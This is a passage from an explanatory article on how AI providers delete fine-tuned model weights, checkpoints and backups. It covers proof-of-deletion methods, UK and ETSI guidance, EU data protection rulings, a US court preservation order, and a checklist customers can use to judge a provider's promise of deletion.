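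A provider could still use such a test on a single training machine after disconnecting it from the network. If the machine passed, that would be good evidence that it no longer held the base weights in the storage the test had filled. It would provide no evidence about backups or other servers.

Quantum methods are meant to give a stronger guarantee. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed how someone holding a message encoded in quantum particles could prove they had given up the ability to read it. Producing the proof destroys the information. This works only if the holder never had the key while holding the message, since otherwise they could have read it and kept an ordinary copy. A provider needs readable weights to run a model, so this method can't show that a provider has deleted a model it has already served.

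### Rules on disposal

Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), an organisation that retires a model has to involve its data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". A data custodian controls permission to use the data, and for a fine-tuned model this will often be the customer. The code is voluntary, and its principle on disposal sets no deadline.

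The quoted rule doesn't mention weights, although the principle's title refers to models. The UK government's accompanying implementation guide is more specific, with examples that include deleting model weights and intermediate versions, warning customers before a public language-model service closes, and having data custodians validate the deletions.

The same guide recommends that language-model platforms keep fine-tuning checkpoints to recover from attacks. A provider can follow both pieces of advice if each recovery checkpoint has an expiry date and appears in the registry.

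The government wrote the code as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, based on the code in April 2025, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. Customers can cite the standard in a contract, but should add their own time limits for backups.

Data protection law can apply to the weights themselves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could obtain personal data from the model must be insignificant, whether by extracting it directly or through queries. Regulators decide this case by case.

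If the insurer's model can repeat policyholders' details, deleting the training examples may therefore not be enough. The opinion notes that regulators can order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully if lesser measures won't work. AWS similarly advises that customers who accidentally train a Bedrock model on confidential data can delete the model, remove that data from the examples and train again.

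The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, also requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to delete or return the data, as the customer chooses, when the service ends. The company must delete existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. A contract can make clear that fine-tuned weights and checkpoints must be deleted too by listing them among the material to delete.

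### Court orders that prevent deletion

A court can require a provider to keep data the provider has promised to delete. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, but not those of some business customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025.

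The order covered logs of answers, so it doesn't show that courts routinely order providers to keep customers' weights. But a court could reasonably want a fine-tuned model as evidence, for example if policyholders claimed that the insurer's model had rejected them unfairly. The insurer's contract should require the provider to tell the insurer about such an order if the law allows, and to resume deletion when the order ends.

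Preserving evidence rarely requires keeping every copy. If the court agrees, the provider can keep one encrypted copy of the relevant version in a separate access domain and delete the rest. If that version is an adapter, the preservation order could also delay deletion of its base model.

### A checklist for a provider's promise

A customer or auditor can use these questions to judge a promise of deletion:

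- Does it name finished weights, intermediate checkpoints, adapters and merged models? "Customer data" alone is too vague.
- Does it cover every region, serving cache, container image and backup, including those on another company's cloud?
- What is the maximum number of days from the request to the expiry of the last backup? Google's general limit of 180 days is a useful comparison.
- Will the provider delete the weights automatically after access ends, or does the customer have to ask?
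- Does the model have its own data keys, and who else holds copies of them or of the root key?
- Does revoking the customer's key stop running deployments? If it doesn't, who deletes them, and how quickly?
- Can any other customer's file depend on this model's matrices?
- Which laws, court orders or audits could delay deletion, and will the provider tell the customer about them?
- Will the customer receive a dated record that lists every copy and any exceptions?
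- Has an outside auditor tried to find and restore a deleted test model?
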